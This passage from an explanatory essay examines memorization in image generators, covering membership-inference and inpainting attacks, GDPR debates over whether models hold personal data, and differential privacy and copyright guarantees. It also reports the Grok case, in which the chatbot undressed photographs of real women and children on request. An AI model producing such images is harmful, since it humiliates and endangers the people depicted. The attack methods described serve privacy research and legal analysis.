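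Carlini and colleagues got much better results with the likelihood-ratio attack, which judges each picture against its own record:

1. The attacker trains a number of comparison models, called shadow models, each on a random part of the data. Some of them train on the picture in question and some don't.
2. The attacker measures the picture's error in every shadow model and sorts the errors into those two groups.
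3. The attacker fits a bell curve to each group.
4. The attacker measures the picture's error, e, in the model under attack and compares the two curves at that value.

The attacker concludes that the picture was in the training set if

Pr(e | the model trained on it) > Pr(e | the model didn't train on it)

Suppose a picture's error averages 0.020 in shadow models that trained on it and 0.030 in the others, with a standard deviation of 0.004 in both groups. If the model under attack has an error of 0.022, the curve for the models that trained on the picture is about 6.5 times as high at that point as the curve for the others, so the picture was probably in the training set.

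For a diffusion model, the error also depends on how much noise the attacker adds. The model can predict the noise accurately for any picture if there is too little of it, and prediction is hard for every picture if there is too much. The best results came from fairly light noise, between steps 50 and 300 on a scale of 1,000.

On the small CIFAR-10 models, the attack identified 71% of the training pictures while wrongly flagging 1% of the others. Extraction, on slightly different models, had recovered only 2.5% of the collection. Carlini and colleagues regard extraction as the more serious privacy problem, but warn that extraction results may severely underestimate how much information leaks.

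The two percentages also measure different things. Extraction gives an attacker a picture they didn't have. Membership inference only lets them learn whether a picture they already hold was in the training data, so it reveals nothing more about what the person in it looks like.

A 1% error rate can also make most flags wrong when few of the pictures being checked were in the training set. Suppose an attacker checks a million pictures, of which 1,000 were in the training set. The attack correctly flags about 700 of these but wrongly flags about 9,990 others, so only about 7% of the flagged pictures are training pictures. The researchers improved the attack by averaging over several random draws of noise and over mirrored versions of each picture. At a stricter error rate of 0.1%, this raised the share of training pictures identified from 7% to 44%. In the same example, about 31% of the flagged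 pictures would then be training pictures.

The 71% figure also may not apply to commercial models. The attacker needed access to the model's internal workings and enough similar data to train shadow models. The small models had also seen the same 25,000 pictures many times. Mireshghallah reports in *Privacy, Copyright and Data Integrity* how much repetition matters for text. On a language model that had made about ten passes over a small collection, the best attack scored 0.79 on a scale where 0.5 is no better than guessing. On models that had read a huge collection about once, several attacks scored between 0.50 and 0.55. An image generator trained on hundreds of millions of pictures may be closer to the second case, except for pictures repeated in its training data.

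### Restoring the missing half of a picture

An attacker may also have part of a picture and want the rest. For example, they might have a cropped group photograph and want to see who was standing at the edge. Carlini and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-10 by hiding the left half of a picture and having a diffusion model fill it in, a technique called inpainting.

For each of 100 pictures, they generated 5,000 completions. They ranked these by dividing the model's error on each one by the error of another model that hadn't trained on the picture. This favours completions on which the first model's error is unusually low over ones on which any model's error would be low. They kept the ten best and measured how far these were from the true picture. They did this with some models that had trained on the picture and some that hadn't.

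The completions were substantially closer to the original when the model had trained on it. In the printed examples, the model trained on the image restored something very like the real animal, while the other model's output didn't resemble it. The researchers concluded that attacks work far better when the attacker already knows part of the picture.

The comparison with an untrained model is essential because a threshold on the whole picture would be misleading. The attacker supplied the right half, so it matches perfectly. If the model guessed the left half badly, with every value wrong by 0.2, the distance for the whole picture would be 0.2 × √0.5, or about 0.14. That would still count as a near copy at the 0.15 threshold.

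Software can also fill a gap with plausible details that it never saw. Lee, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Deepfakes, Phrenology, Surveillance, and More! A Taxonomy of AI Privacy Risks*, describe people using TecoGAN, a video-sharpening program, on censored images of genitalia. The result may not match the person's body, but viewers may believe it does. The inpainting experiment can show whether a model has memorized the hidden part, but a convincing invention can humiliate someone even if the model hasn't.

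### Undressed by Grok

The best-documented recent case of fabricated pictures involves Grok, a chatbot built into Elon Musk's social network X. Simmons & Simmons' *Grok, generative AI and the UK Online Safety Act* describes how users discovered in late 2025 that Grok would edit photographs of real women and children to remove their clothes. The edited pictures spread widely on X.

AI Forensics, a research group, studied images from 50,000 posts that mentioned Grok between 25 December and 1 January. Computer Weekly reported that 53% of the images contained people in "minimal attire", and that 81% of these people appeared to be women. These figures don't measure the number of victims, because some of the people may have been invented or may have consented, but they do show that many users were making such images with Grok.

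Ofcom, the UK's online safety regulator, contacted X on 5 January and opened a formal investigation a week later. By 15 January X had restricted altering pictures of real people. Ofcom (2026) welcomed the change but kept the investigation open. According to Taylor Wessing (2026), the restrictions reportedly covered the Grok account's public posts but not the separate Grok assistant on X, and people could still make swimwear pictures of real people in the UK, France and Belgium that morning. In February Ofcom explained the next steps in the investigation and the limits on how the UK's Online Safety Act applies to AI chatbots.

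The near-copy test is almost no help with these pictures, because it compares output with training data and the photographs here came from users. You could measure the distance from the uploaded photograph instead. But if the woman's clothes fill a fifth of the frame and the alteration changes every value there by 0.3, the distance is 0.3 × √0.2, or about 0.13. The altered picture would count as the same as the original, even though all the harm comes from the alteration.

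Recent laws don't depend on training data either. In the UK, it is a crime to share an intimate image without consent or to threaten to share one. The Data (Use and Access) Act of 2025 also made it an offence to create such an image or to ask for one, according to Compliance Week's *U.K. regulators move to curb AI nudification tools* (2026). Under that rule, someone who types the request can commit a crime even if nobody else sees the result.

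The US Take It Down Act, signed in May 2025, makes it a federal crime to knowingly publish intimate pictures of identifiable people without their consent. It expressly covers "digital forgeries", or realistic fakes made with AI or other software. For pictures of adults, the prosecution must also show that the publisher intended or caused harm. Since May 2026, platforms have had to take such pictures down within 48 hours of a valid request and make reasonable efforts to remove known identical copies. Matching software is useful for finding those copies, but it compares new uploads with the reported picture and doesn't need the training set.

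Fabricated pictures that aren't sexual can also do damage. A realistic image of a schoolteacher in handcuffs could get him fired, and neither law would cover it. He would have to sue for defamation or, in much of the United States, claim that the picture puts him in a "false light". False light is one of four privacy wrongs that the legal scholar William Prosser identified in 1960, as Solove recounts in *A taxonomy of privacy*. Both claims depend on the picture being false, so a near copy of a genuine arrest photograph would usually give him a weaker claim, even though it would be better evidence of memorization.

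Lee, Yang and colleagues applied an adapted version of Solove's categories to 321 reported incidents involving AI and privacy, and concluded that AI had created or worsened the risk in 298 of them. They treat deepfake pornography as a new form of exposure, and realistic fakes more generally as distortion. Their figures don't measure how common each harm is, because the incidents came from news reports. But the incidents do show that many privacy harms involve no copied training data.

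### Memorization, knowledge of a face, or use?

One way to find the cause of a harm is to ask what would have prevented it. If a model returns Lapine's clinical photograph, the developer could have prevented this by leaving the photograph out of the training set, and removing repeated copies might also have helped. The harm therefore comes from memorization, which the near-copy test can detect.

Removing any one photograph from the training data would make almost no difference to the Obama picture, because the model learned his face from many. A developer who wanted to prevent such pictures would have to remove nearly all photographs of him, strip his name from the captions, or block prompts that mention him. Each of these would also prevent legitimate pictures, such as satire. The harm, if there is any, comes from the model's general knowledge of his face combined with what a user asked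 it to draw.

In the Grok case, even removing every photograph of the victim from the training data wouldn't have protected her. The user supplied her face, and the model needed only a general knowledge of bodies and clothing. The harm came mainly from how people used the model, but X was also responsible. It offered a tool that accepted photographs of strangers and posted the results in public, and its later restrictions show that it could have refused many of these requests from the start.

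Contextual integrity fits this case less neatly than Lapine's. The woman may have posted the original photograph for anyone to see, so the recipients needn't have changed, and the fake contains no true information about her body. The computer scientist Anupam Datta proposed adding a sixth feature, how the information is used, and Nissenbaum says she is increasingly persuaded by it. That addition would help, because posting a picture for others to look at isn't an invitation to undress the person in it. Solove's distortion and exposure describe the harm more directly, but his list doesn't cover how serious each problem is or what to do when privacy conflicts with something else.

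### What a near copy can still prove

The near-copy test may miss most of these harms, but it may still provide the best evidence of one of them, the leak Carlini was concerned about when he warned hospitals about releasing models trained on patients' records.

A hospital would find it hard to dismiss a near copy of a patient's scan. A recognisable new picture of her might come from photographs on her social media accounts, and a membership inference result is a statistical judgement that requires already having the scan. But if someone who has never seen the scan prompts the model and gets a detailed match, the hospital can't attribute the match to chance or say that the attacker already had the scan. The match still has to be specific to her, because X-rays of two healthy chests may look alike.

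This evidence matters especially for synthetic data. Some developers propose training a model on confidential images and releasing only the generated pictures, which they assume show no real person. Carlini and colleagues warn that diffusion models may be unfit for this, because a generated scan could be a near copy of a real one. They also found that unusual pictures can be easier to extract, so a patient with a rare condition may be at greater risk than most.

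An outsider may struggle to find such a copy. According to *Cyclic Denoising Reveals Ultrastable Memories in Diffusion Models*, earlier extraction methods relied on extra help, such as captions or access to the training set. Someone who got a patient's face from a hospital's model might not know whether it belonged to a real person, though getting the same face from many different seeds would strongly suggest that it did. The hospital could check the picture against its records, and the patient could check it against her own copy of the photograph if she had kept one.

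## Does a model that has memorized photographs hold personal data?

A data protection regulator would also ask a hospital in that position whether the model itself contains personal data. If it does, the hospital needs a legal basis under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) to keep the model or pass it on, and patients have rights over it. If it doesn't, the GDPR covers the training and any personal data in the output, but not the model's weights.

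A regulator applying the GDPR asks whether information relates to an identifiable person, rather than comparing two works as a court does in a copyright case. Under Recital 26, an explanatory passage in the regulation, regulators should consider all the means that the organisation or anyone else is reasonably likely to use to identify the person, given the cost, time and available technology. If nobody could identify anyone by such means, the information is anonymous and the GDPR doesn't apply to it.

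The EU's Court of Justice (CJEU) has read the definition of personal data broadly. In *Breyer* (2016), a case about the internet addresses of website visitors, it held that the information needed to identify someone doesn't all have to be held by one party. But it excluded cases where identifying the person would be illegal or take disproportionate effort. In *Nowak* (2017), a case about exam answers, it held that the information doesn't have to be private or sensitive. A portrait on a public website is therefore personal data, even if the person in it doesn't mind everyone seeing it.

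### When a model counts as anonymous

In September 2024 the Irish regulator asked the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together Europe's national data protection regulators, whether a model trained on personal data is itself personal data. The EDPB answered in *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024) that it depends on the model.

Some models can't be anonymous because their developers built them to provide information about people in the training data. The EDPB's example is a model tuned on one person's recordings to mimic their voice. An image generator that someone has tuned on photographs of one woman, so that it can draw her, is a close equivalent. In other models, personal data may remain "absorbed" in the weights without anyone intending it. For a regulator to accept that such a model is anonymous, two things must be very unlikely for every person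 in the training data:

- that someone with access to the weights could extract personal data about that person, and
- that someone could get such data by querying the model, whether or not they meant to.

A developer who claims that a model is anonymous has to supply the evidence, whereas a copyright owner has to prove that someone copied the work. If a regulator can't confirm the model's anonymity from the developer's documents, it may conclude that the developer has breached its duty to demonstrate compliance. The EDPB also warns that passing a test against a known attack is evidence only of resistance to that attack. A search that found no near copies would therefore give a regulator little evidence that the model is anonymous.

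| | Eidetic memorization | Test for an anonymous model |
|---|---|---|
| Distance | Measured between a generated picture and a training picture | Not measured; the output only has to relate to someone in the training data |
| Threshold | 0.15 for Stable Diffusion | The likelihood must be "insignificant" for every person |
| Duplicates | At most k near copies in the training set | No limit |
| Effort | An efficient procedure, in practice hundreds of images per caption | All means reasonably likely to be used |
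| Who is asking | Someone with access to the model but not the picture | The developer or anyone else who might get access, even by accident |

Without the limit on duplicates, a portrait is personal data whether it appears in the training set once or 5,000 times. The EDPB tells regulators to consider how unusual the training records are, but only because this affects how easily someone could identify the people in them.

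The missing distance measure matters more. The EDPB counts a model's inferences about a person as personal data, even if they are inaccurate. Stable Diffusion's new picture of Barack Obama was far from any single training photograph, but it relates to an identifiable living person whose photographs were in the training data. Read literally, the test would mean that no generator able to draw real, living people by name is anonymous. A near copy of someone's face is good evidence that a model holds personal data, but a model can hold personal data without producing a near copy.

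The EDPB also expects regulators to be stricter about a model that anyone can download than about one that only a company's employees can use, because they can't know who will try to extract data from a public model, or how.

### The argument that language models store no personal data

In July 2024, five months before the Opinion, Hamburg's data protection authority took a much firmer position, arguing in *Large Language Models and Personal Data* (2024) that language models don't store personal data at all.

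The argument starts with how these models process text. A program cuts it into fragments, so "Mia Müller" becomes "M", "ia", "Mü" and "ller". During training, the model learns which fragments tend to follow others. It learns that "ller" often comes after "Mü", which is a fact about German rather than about any particular Mia Müller. The Hamburg regulators contrast this with what the CJEU has treated as personal data, such as IP addresses and vehicle identification numbers, which are meant to point to a particular device, car or person.

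They accept that researchers have extracted training data, but doubt this shows that the model stores personal data in the legal sense. In their view, an attacker needs expertise, money and the original training data to check the results against, and may be breaking German law. They suggest this could be the kind of disproportionate effort that *Breyer* excludes.

On this view, a company can keep a language model on its server without processing personal data. People can't demand access to the model or erasure from it, but they can demand access to or erasure of users' inputs and the chatbot's answers. Unlawful training also doesn't make it unlawful for another company to use the finished model. Denmark's regulator had already compared a model to a statistical report in 2023.

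The argument about fragments doesn't show that a model holds no personal data. The letters in a name identify nobody by themselves, yet a list of patients' names is personal data because the letters are in a particular order. Whether a model holds personal data therefore depends on whether someone can recover that order from it. The Hamburg DPA also correctly points out that no key will restore the whole training set, as a key would for an encrypted file, but a model can lose nearly all of its training data and still hold one person's phone number.

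The EDPB rejected the general claim but didn't rule out that a particular language model might be anonymous. It also disagreed about the consequences of unlawful training. If a model still holds personal data, a company that adopts it should check whether the developer obtained that data lawfully. If the developer has made the model anonymous, the unlawful training shouldn't affect its later use. Germany's federal regulator, the BfDI, responded to the Opinion with a public consultation on personal data in AI models, which ran until August 2025 (*Consultation on the data protection-compliant handling of personal data in AI models*, 2025).

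### The argument that some models are personal data

Veale, Binns and Edwards had made the opposite case six years earlier in *Algorithms that remember* (2018). They argued that models which leak their training data resemble pseudonymised data. Pseudonymised data has had names removed that can be restored with a key kept elsewhere, and it is still personal data under the GDPR.

Suppose a hospital trains a model on patients' records and gives it to a company that already knows some facts about the same patients. If the company can use those facts to recover other facts from the model, its own records work as the key. Researchers have already done this kind of recovery, using patients' demographic information to work out their genetic markers from a model that recommends doses of a blood thinner. Veale and colleagues thought that in such a case the model is probably personal data too. After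 *Breyer*, that could be true even if different parties hold the model and the key.

Veale and colleagues also thought that the result of membership inference would be personal data, because under *Nowak* any information about a person can count, including the fact that she was in a training set. The Hamburg DPA, by contrast, says that such results concern the likely contents of the training data, not what the model stores. Veale and colleagues were cautious in assessing the practical risk and knew of no such attack outside research.

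*Breyer* leaves room for both positions, which differ mainly over how much effort extraction takes. Vischer's *Language models with and without personal data*, an analysis by a Swiss law firm, treats the prompt as the key to the data and asks how likely someone is to use it in a given application. This is a better question than whether language models in general "store" anything, because the answer can differ between models and between people in the same model's training data.

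### Faces are different from names

The Hamburg paper is about language models, and much of its argument doesn't apply to photographs. Stable Diffusion doesn't build a portrait by choosing from a fixed list of fragments. Some other generators do work with sequences of codes, but Kowalczuk and colleagues showed that they can still reproduce training pictures.

The point about coincidence is also weaker for image generators. The Hamburg DPA notes that a language model may produce a true statement about someone by chance. A model might guess that a person called Müller lives in Germany, but it couldn't produce a near copy of her portrait by luck. Anyone who knows what she looks like can recognise her, so the user doesn't need the training data to check the result. Getting the Lotz portrait out of Stable Diffusion took a three-word prompt, not a sophisticated attack.

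The argument for treating models as personal data carries over better. Veale and colleagues cite an experiment in which researchers reconstructed faces from face recognition systems. Skilled online workers could use a reconstruction to pick the right person out of a line-up with 95% accuracy. A reconstruction doesn't have to match any photograph closely to identify someone, so it could do so and still fail the near-copy test.

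An image generator is harder to attack than a face recognition system in one respect. A face recognition system has a label for each person it recognises, and an attacker can search for the face that best fits a label. An image generator has only the words in its training captions, so an attacker can use a person's name in the same way if a caption included it, but a caption like "happy customer" is much less useful.

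### One prompt in 350,000

Suppose a physiotherapist in Ghent has her portrait on her practice's website. Researchers test a publicly downloadable image generator with 350,000 captions from its training data. Only one caption produces a near copy of a training picture, and that picture is her portrait. Is the model personal data?

The model copies a picture for only one in 350,000 captions, but the EDPB wants the likelihood of extracting personal data to be insignificant for each person. For a person whose photograph the model has memorized, that likelihood depends on how easily someone could come up with the caption that reproduces it, however many other captions are harmless.

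If the caption of a woman's photograph is her name and profession, anyone looking for her might type it as a prompt. The model is then personal data under the EDPB's test, and I can't see a good argument against this.

If the caption is "spring newsletter header", an outsider would have to search blindly. Someone who tried 1,000 of the 350,000 captions would have this chance of including the right one:

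1,000 / 350,000 ≈ 0.3%

Repeating the full 2023 search, which generated 175 million images, would take one computer about five and a half years at one image a second. A regulator could reasonably call that a disproportionate effort for an outsider, although the time will fall as computers get faster. The developer is in a different position because it has the list of captions, and the EDPB takes identification by the developer into account. So the model is probably still personal data for the developer, while someone with only the weights could argue that it isn't personal data for them.

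The developer can hold personal data lawfully if it has a legal ground, which for scraped photographs would normally be a legitimate interest. The developer would have to show that the interest is lawful, that pursuing it requires the pictured woman's data, and that her interests don't outweigh it. The EDPB advises regulators to consider what she could reasonably expect, including whether her picture was public and whether she knew it was online. A portrait she published to attract clients would weigh less heavily in her favour than a photograph from a patient's file.

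### What she could demand

**Access.** She could ask the developer whether it holds data about her, what the data is, where it came from and who has received it. She couldn't expect a copy of the whole model, because that might expose other people. Veale and colleagues also doubted that people could easily obtain data recoverable from a model, because it is unlikely to have a name attached. That is less of a problem here, since the researchers have found the prompt and the developer can run it. The source and the recipients may be the most useful part of the answer, because she would learn from them who else has the picture.

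The right to erasure has exceptions and is hard to carry out. The developer could delete every copy of her portrait from the training data and retrain the model, which would remove the picture but might be very expensive. Veale and colleagues observed that removing one person usually changes a model very little, but she is an exception because the model has memorized her picture.

The developer could instead change the existing weights to remove the portrait. In 2018, Veale and colleagues described such methods as barely explored. Developers now have several, but the ones that Di and colleagues tested tended to leave copied foregrounds behind, which in a portrait would include the person's face.

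The easiest option is to block the prompt or filter the output. Google did something similar when it removed links from search results without removing them from its trained search model. If the Hamburg DPA's reasoning applied to image models, she could make demands only about inputs and outputs, so a filter might be enough. In the EDPB's view, a filter can make queries less likely to return her picture but may do nothing to stop someone who has the weights. Anyone can download this model, so a filter on the developer's website would not change other copies.

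If the developer relies on legitimate interest, the woman in the portrait can object on grounds relating to her particular situation. The developer must then stop using her data unless it has compelling reasons that override her interests. But her data is mixed into the same weights as everyone else's, and every query uses those weights, so her objection might require the developer to stop using the whole model. Veale and colleagues thought this reading of the law possible but probably disproportionate. A regulator would more likely require the developer to remove or block her portrait.

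### What has changed since 2024

The CJEU's *Judgment of the Court in Case C-413/23 P* (2025) concerned comments that an EU agency had collected from a failed bank's shareholders and creditors. The agency replaced their names with codes and passed the comments to the consultancy Deloitte. In September 2025 the court held that coded data isn't necessarily personal data for everyone who holds it, because a recipient may have no realistic way to identify the people. Chiara (2025), in *The Court of Justice Upholds a Relative Approach*, calls this a relative approach to data protection.

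The ruling supports distinguishing between a developer who has the captions and an outsider who doesn't. It would help a company much less if its model returned the physiotherapist's portrait when someone typed her name, because the company would need no secret key to link the portrait to her.

Two months later the European Commission proposed writing a relative approach into the GDPR in its Digital Omnibus package. Under the proposal, information wouldn't be personal data for an organisation merely because someone else could identify the person. In February 2026 the EDPB and the EDPS, which supervises data protection in the EU's own institutions, urged lawmakers to reject the change (EDPB and EDPS, 2026). They argued that it went beyond the court's rulings and would significantly narrow the concept of personal data. Tar (2026) reported in July, in *EU digital reform shouldn't amend personal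 data definition, says key lawmaker*, that Marina Kaljurand, who is drafting the European Parliament's position, also said the definition shouldn't change.

According to White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*, the member states agreed their negotiating position on 21 October 2026 and kept the existing definition. Parliament hadn't yet settled its position, so the law could still change.

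The member states' text could also affect image models through a new article on legitimate interest in AI. The campaign group noyb, which opposes the article, says in *AI* (2026) that companies would automatically have an overriding legitimate interest in using personal data for AI, though people would keep the right to object. White describes the change more neutrally, as clarifying the legal ground while still requiring safeguards. If noyb is right, the physiotherapist's portrait would still be personal data, but she would find it much harder to argue that the developer had no right to use it, and would have to rely on her right to object.

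EU lawmakers are dealing separately with fabricated nudes like the ones users made with Grok. In June 2026 Parliament approved a ban on "nudifier" apps, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2026).

### The United States

The US has no general federal law like the GDPR, so the answer depends on the state and the kind of data. California comes closest to the EDPB's view. Since 2025 its consumer privacy law has stated that personal information can exist in an AI system that can output it. But the law excludes much publicly available information, so a portrait that a Californian physiotherapist put on her own website might fall outside it.

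Federal regulators can sometimes force a company to delete a model without deciding whether it contains personal data. In 2021 the Federal Trade Commission, which polices unfair and deceptive business practices, settled allegations that Everalbum, the maker of a photo storage app, had misled users about face recognition and about deleting their pictures. Everalbum had to delete the models and algorithms it had developed from those pictures, even though no one had extracted faces from them to make the case.

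## Would a different mathematical definition settle these questions?

The near-copy test measures how closely a generated picture resembles a training picture. Other definitions depend on whether the model would have produced the picture without training on the original. This seems closer to the law, because copyright law allows coincidental resemblance. In *Feist*, the Supreme Court imagined two poets who write identical poems without knowing of each other, and said that both poems are original. *On Provable Copyright Protection for Generative Models* (Vyas, Kakade and Barak, 2023) quotes that passage above its own definition. This approach also makes sense for privacy, because if a hospital's model would behave the same way without one patient's scan, it can't reveal much that only her scan contains.

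### Differential privacy

Differential privacy, which computer scientists introduced in 2006, limits how much any one item in a dataset can affect the result of a computation. For an image generator, it is a property of the training procedure. A procedure A is differentially private if the following holds for every two training sets S and S′ that differ by one item, and for every set of outcomes E:

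Pr[A(S) ∈ E] ≤ e^ε · Pr[A(S′) ∈ E]

Training involves chance, so running A twice on the same pictures gives two slightly different models. The left side is the probability that training on S produces a model in the set E, which might contain every model that returns the Lotz portrait when someone types her name. The right side uses the same probability for S′, which differs from S by one picture. The privacy budget ε limits how far apart the two probabilities can be. The inequality also holds with S and S′ swapped, so one picture can't make any outcome much more or much less likely. Practical versions usually add a very small constant to the right side, which lets the guarantee fail occasionally.

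With ε = 0.1, the factor e^ε is about 1.105. If training without the portrait had a one-in-a-billion chance of producing a model that returns it, adding the portrait once could raise that chance to at most 1.105 in a billion. Unlike a search for near copies, this guarantee covers anything people later do with the model, however many prompts they try and even if they have the weights.

Developers get the guarantee of differential privacy by limiting how far each example can move the weights and by adding random noise during training. *VaultGemma* (2025) describes a language model that Google trained this way. The developers sampled about a million training passages, gave the model 50 word fragments from each, and checked whether it produced exactly the next 50. They detected no memorization, but did detect it in every Gemma model trained without the guarantee.

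The noise also makes the model worse. *Generalization and Memorization in Rectified Flow* (2026) calls this trade-off severe for generative models, which must train on good pictures many times to produce good images, even though each repetition makes memorization more likely.

### A hundred copies of one picture

The inequality covers one item, but web collections repeat pictures. Suppose a training set holds 100 copies of a portrait and ε is 0.1. To compare this set with one that lacks the portrait, you have to remove the copies one at a time, and each removal can change the probability by a factor of e^0.1. Together, the removals allow a change of

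(e^0.1)^100 = e^10 ≈ 22,026

A one-in-a-billion chance could therefore rise to about one in 45,000. With 208 copies, far fewer than some pictures have in LAION, the upper limit on that chance exceeds 100%, so the guarantee no longer restricts it.

The limit describes the worst case, and the model may never copy the portrait. But differential privacy's guarantee is weakest for heavily repeated pictures, which models are most likely to memorize. It would do little to protect a woman whose intimate photograph other people had reposted on hundreds of websites.

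A developer can protect a larger unit than one picture, such as everything from one person. *How to DP-fy Your Data* (2025) recommends this where possible, but warns that very large units make the guarantee much harder to achieve. The developer also has to know which pictures belong together. A hospital knows which scans are of the same patient, while a company that scrapes the web may not notice that a cropped photograph is a copy of one it already has.

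Copyright makes the choice of unit harder. In *Randomization Techniques to Mitigate the Risk of Copyright Infringement*, Chen, Kairouz and colleagues (2024) ask whether the unit for Harry Potter should be a chapter, a volume or the whole series. They add that nobody can isolate every excerpt, quotation and piece of fan fiction on the internet.

### Near access-freeness

Vyas and colleagues argue that copyright needs a different guarantee from privacy. If a model reveals a patient's diagnosis, it violates her privacy however it words the answer. For copyright, the expression is what counts. Their definition, near access-freeness, therefore restricts what a model produces and not what its weights contain. Elkin-Koren, Hacohen and colleagues (2024), in *Can Copyright be Reduced to Privacy?*, write it as a condition that must hold for every protected work c and every possible output z:

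p(z) ≤ e^α · q_c(z)

Here p(z) is the probability that the model produces z, and q_c(z) is the probability that a "safe" model, usually one that never had access to c, produces it. The budget α limits how much likelier the model can be than the safe model to produce z. If c is a studio portrait and z is a near copy of it, the safe model could produce z only by luck. So q_c(z) is tiny, and p(z) must be tiny too if α is small.

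The condition limits only how much more likely the model can be than the safe model to produce something, so the model may be far less likely to produce it. The condition would also allow weights that encode the entire training set, as long as the outputs stay within the limit. A developer who met the condition would still have a problem in a court that treats the weights as a copy, as the Munich court did.

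Vyas and colleagues also describe a way to build such a model. The developer divides the training pictures into two parts, with no protected work in both, and trains a model on each. The combined system gives each picture a probability proportional to the smaller of the two models' probabilities. If one model has memorized a portrait and returns it half the time, but the other would produce it once in a billion attempts, the system uses the one-in-a-billion figure. If both parts contain copies of the portrait, both models may memorize it and the protection disappears.

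A large enough budget makes the condition meaningless. Chen and colleagues report that the budgets Vyas and colleagues achieved ranged from about 10 to 1,000. The budget is an exponent of two, so even a budget of 10 allows a thousandfold increase.

*What Does a Copyright Budget Certify?* (Vijayavallabh, 2026) shows that the limit excludes nothing once e^α · q_c(z) reaches 1. The paper examines *Anchored Decoding* (2026), a method that keeps a language model close to a safe one trained only on permissively licensed text. A typical protected passage was so improbable under the safe model that the limit would allow the system to reproduce it every time only with a budget of about 205 or more. At the published setting, a 200-token answer has a budget of 600. The guarantee excluded none of the 758 passages tested, even though the system never broke its limit.

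### Influence that copyright allows

Elkin-Koren and colleagues, a group of legal scholars, computer scientists and mathematicians, object that both definitions treat a work's influence as the danger. Copyright law encourages new works to draw on works whose copyright has expired and on the ideas, facts and methods in protected ones. Universal was free to make a film about a feud between a Jewish and an Irish father even though Anne Nichols had written a play about one. Fair use can also excuse copying protected expression, and the Supreme Court held that the rap group 2 Live Crew's parody of "Oh, Pretty Woman" could qualify. Requiring that no single work noticeably influence a model would rule out much of what the law allows.

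The definitions can also miss protected expression that reaches a model through another work. Warhol made 16 versions of Goldsmith's photograph of Prince. Suppose a developer trains a model on Warhol's versions but not on the photograph. Removing the photograph from the training data would change nothing, so the model would count as safe for Goldsmith. But the model's output may still infringe her copyright if it relies heavily on the protected expression that Warhol took from her.

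Elkin-Koren and colleagues argue that near access-freeness doesn't escape the first objection, even though the developer chooses the safe models. The safe model for the *Abbey Road* album cover could be one that has seen the cover and learned to make only lawful parodies of it. But the real model has to stay close to the safe model for every protected work, including, say, an unrelated film poster. Suppose the poster's safe model has learned nothing from the album cover and would draw a particular parody of it once in a trillion attempts. With α = 10, the real model could draw that parody at most once in about 45 million attempts, even though the parody has nothing to do with the poster. Allowing the parody would require every safe model to have learned from the album cover.

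They also prove that no model can stay close to two safe models that differ too much. A model that stays close to both can produce only pictures that both might produce, and its probabilities must still add up to 100%. If the two safe models' probabilities overlap by 1%, the real model must be at least a hundred times more likely than one of them to produce some picture.

Cohen (2026), in *Blameless Users in a Clean Room*, agrees with the objections but says it is a straw man to claim that anyone wants to reduce copyright to privacy. Cohen seeks conditions sufficient to prevent copying, which can be improved if they are too strict but fail if they are too lenient.

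That is a fair defence of Cohen's own work, but some researchers do define infringement this way. Man, Wei and Chen, in *Copyright Infringement Detection in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models via Differential Privacy*, say that a model infringes on a work if including the work in training makes some related outputs far more likely. Their test data include human faces, which copyright doesn't protect. *DCS* (2026) uses a similar test, though it says only that a large change suggests potential infringement.

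A more permissive definition would allow a work to influence the output as long as the model credits it, which is roughly what the Lotz portrait's licence requires. Cohen and Zhang (2026), in *Barriers to Counterfactual Credit Attribution for Autoregressive Models*, found two obstacles in language models. A model can credit its sources correctly for each word and still fail to do so for the whole text. Adding credits to an existing model without changing what it writes can also take a number of queries that grows exponentially with the length of the text. Even with these obstacles solved, credit alone wouldn't make it lawful to copy a photograph whose owner never gave permission.

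### Copying within the rules

Cohen's main objection to near access-freeness is that it can allow verbatim copying. The first proof uses a contrived training procedure that stores each work under a description of its unprotected ideas and returns the work when a prompt matches that description. In Cohen's example, a prompt asking for rhyming advice about getting on in life returns Dr. Seuss's *Oh, the Places You'll Go!*

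Under the method that divides the training data in two, the model trained on the book returns it with certainty, while the other model could produce almost any text and gives the book a minute probability. The method uses the smaller of the two probabilities for each text, which is zero for every text except the book. Once the system rescales the probabilities to add up to 100%, it returns the book every time, even though the user supplied only ideas. This doesn't contradict the theorem of Vyas and colleagues, because the budget it guarantees depends on the prompt, and for this prompt the budget is too large to be a meaningful limit.

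Cohen's other proof works with any fixed budget, however small. The model answers each question with a coin flip weighted slightly toward the correct value of one binary digit of the training data. With a budget of 0.1, the answer is correct about 53.6% of the time. A user who repeats each question often enough and takes the majority answer can recover the entire training set. Each answer stays within the budget, but the budget doesn't restrict what many answers reveal together.

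Nobody would build these models on purpose, but Cohen also describes experimental evidence from an attack by Li, Shen and Kawaguchi on image generators with this kind of protection. When the attackers used a picture's training caption as the prompt, a single attempt produced an infringing image 0.40% of the time. Trying repeatedly and keeping the closest result raised this to 13.64%. With prompts designed for the attack, the figures were 8.52% and 77.36%. Cohen considers this strong evidence against the method, but notes that the attackers tested a modified version of it.

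### A clean room for careful users

Cohen's alternative borrows from the way companies reverse-engineer products. One team writes down what a product does, and another team that has never seen the product builds its own version from that description. Any similarity is then a coincidence. The definition applies this idea to someone who uses a generative model:

1. Choose a protected work. Remove everything that stems from it from the training data, including adaptations and parodies, and train a model on the rest.
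2. Work out how likely the user is to produce something substantially similar to the work with that model. If the chance is at most β for every protected work, the user is blameless.
3. The training procedure passes if every blameless user who works with the real model has at most a chance κ of copying any protected work.

Under this definition, a user who types out a poem and asks the model to repeat it isn't blameless, because the same copying would happen in the clean room. The definition also covers everything a user does with the model, including repeated prompts, so it closes the gap that the coin-flip model exposes.

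Cohen proves that differential privacy is enough to pass if the training data are "golden", which means that at most one item stems from any copyrighted work. Leaving out the small constant, the risk of copying is at most

κ = (e^ε · N + 1) · β

where N is the number of copyrighted works that the training data draw on. Cohen imagines a model with ε = 5 and N = 200,000. Someone writing a wedding toast might accept a 10% risk, which by this formula requires a β of about 3 in a billion. Stephen King, who might accept a risk of one in a billion, would need about 3 in 10¹⁷. (Cohen gives much easier targets, 10⁻⁶ and 10⁻¹⁵, which seem to leave out the factor e^ε.) Cohen guesses that a conscientious user could achieve a β between one in a million and one in a billion. So the guarantee might just work for the toast, but not for the novelist.

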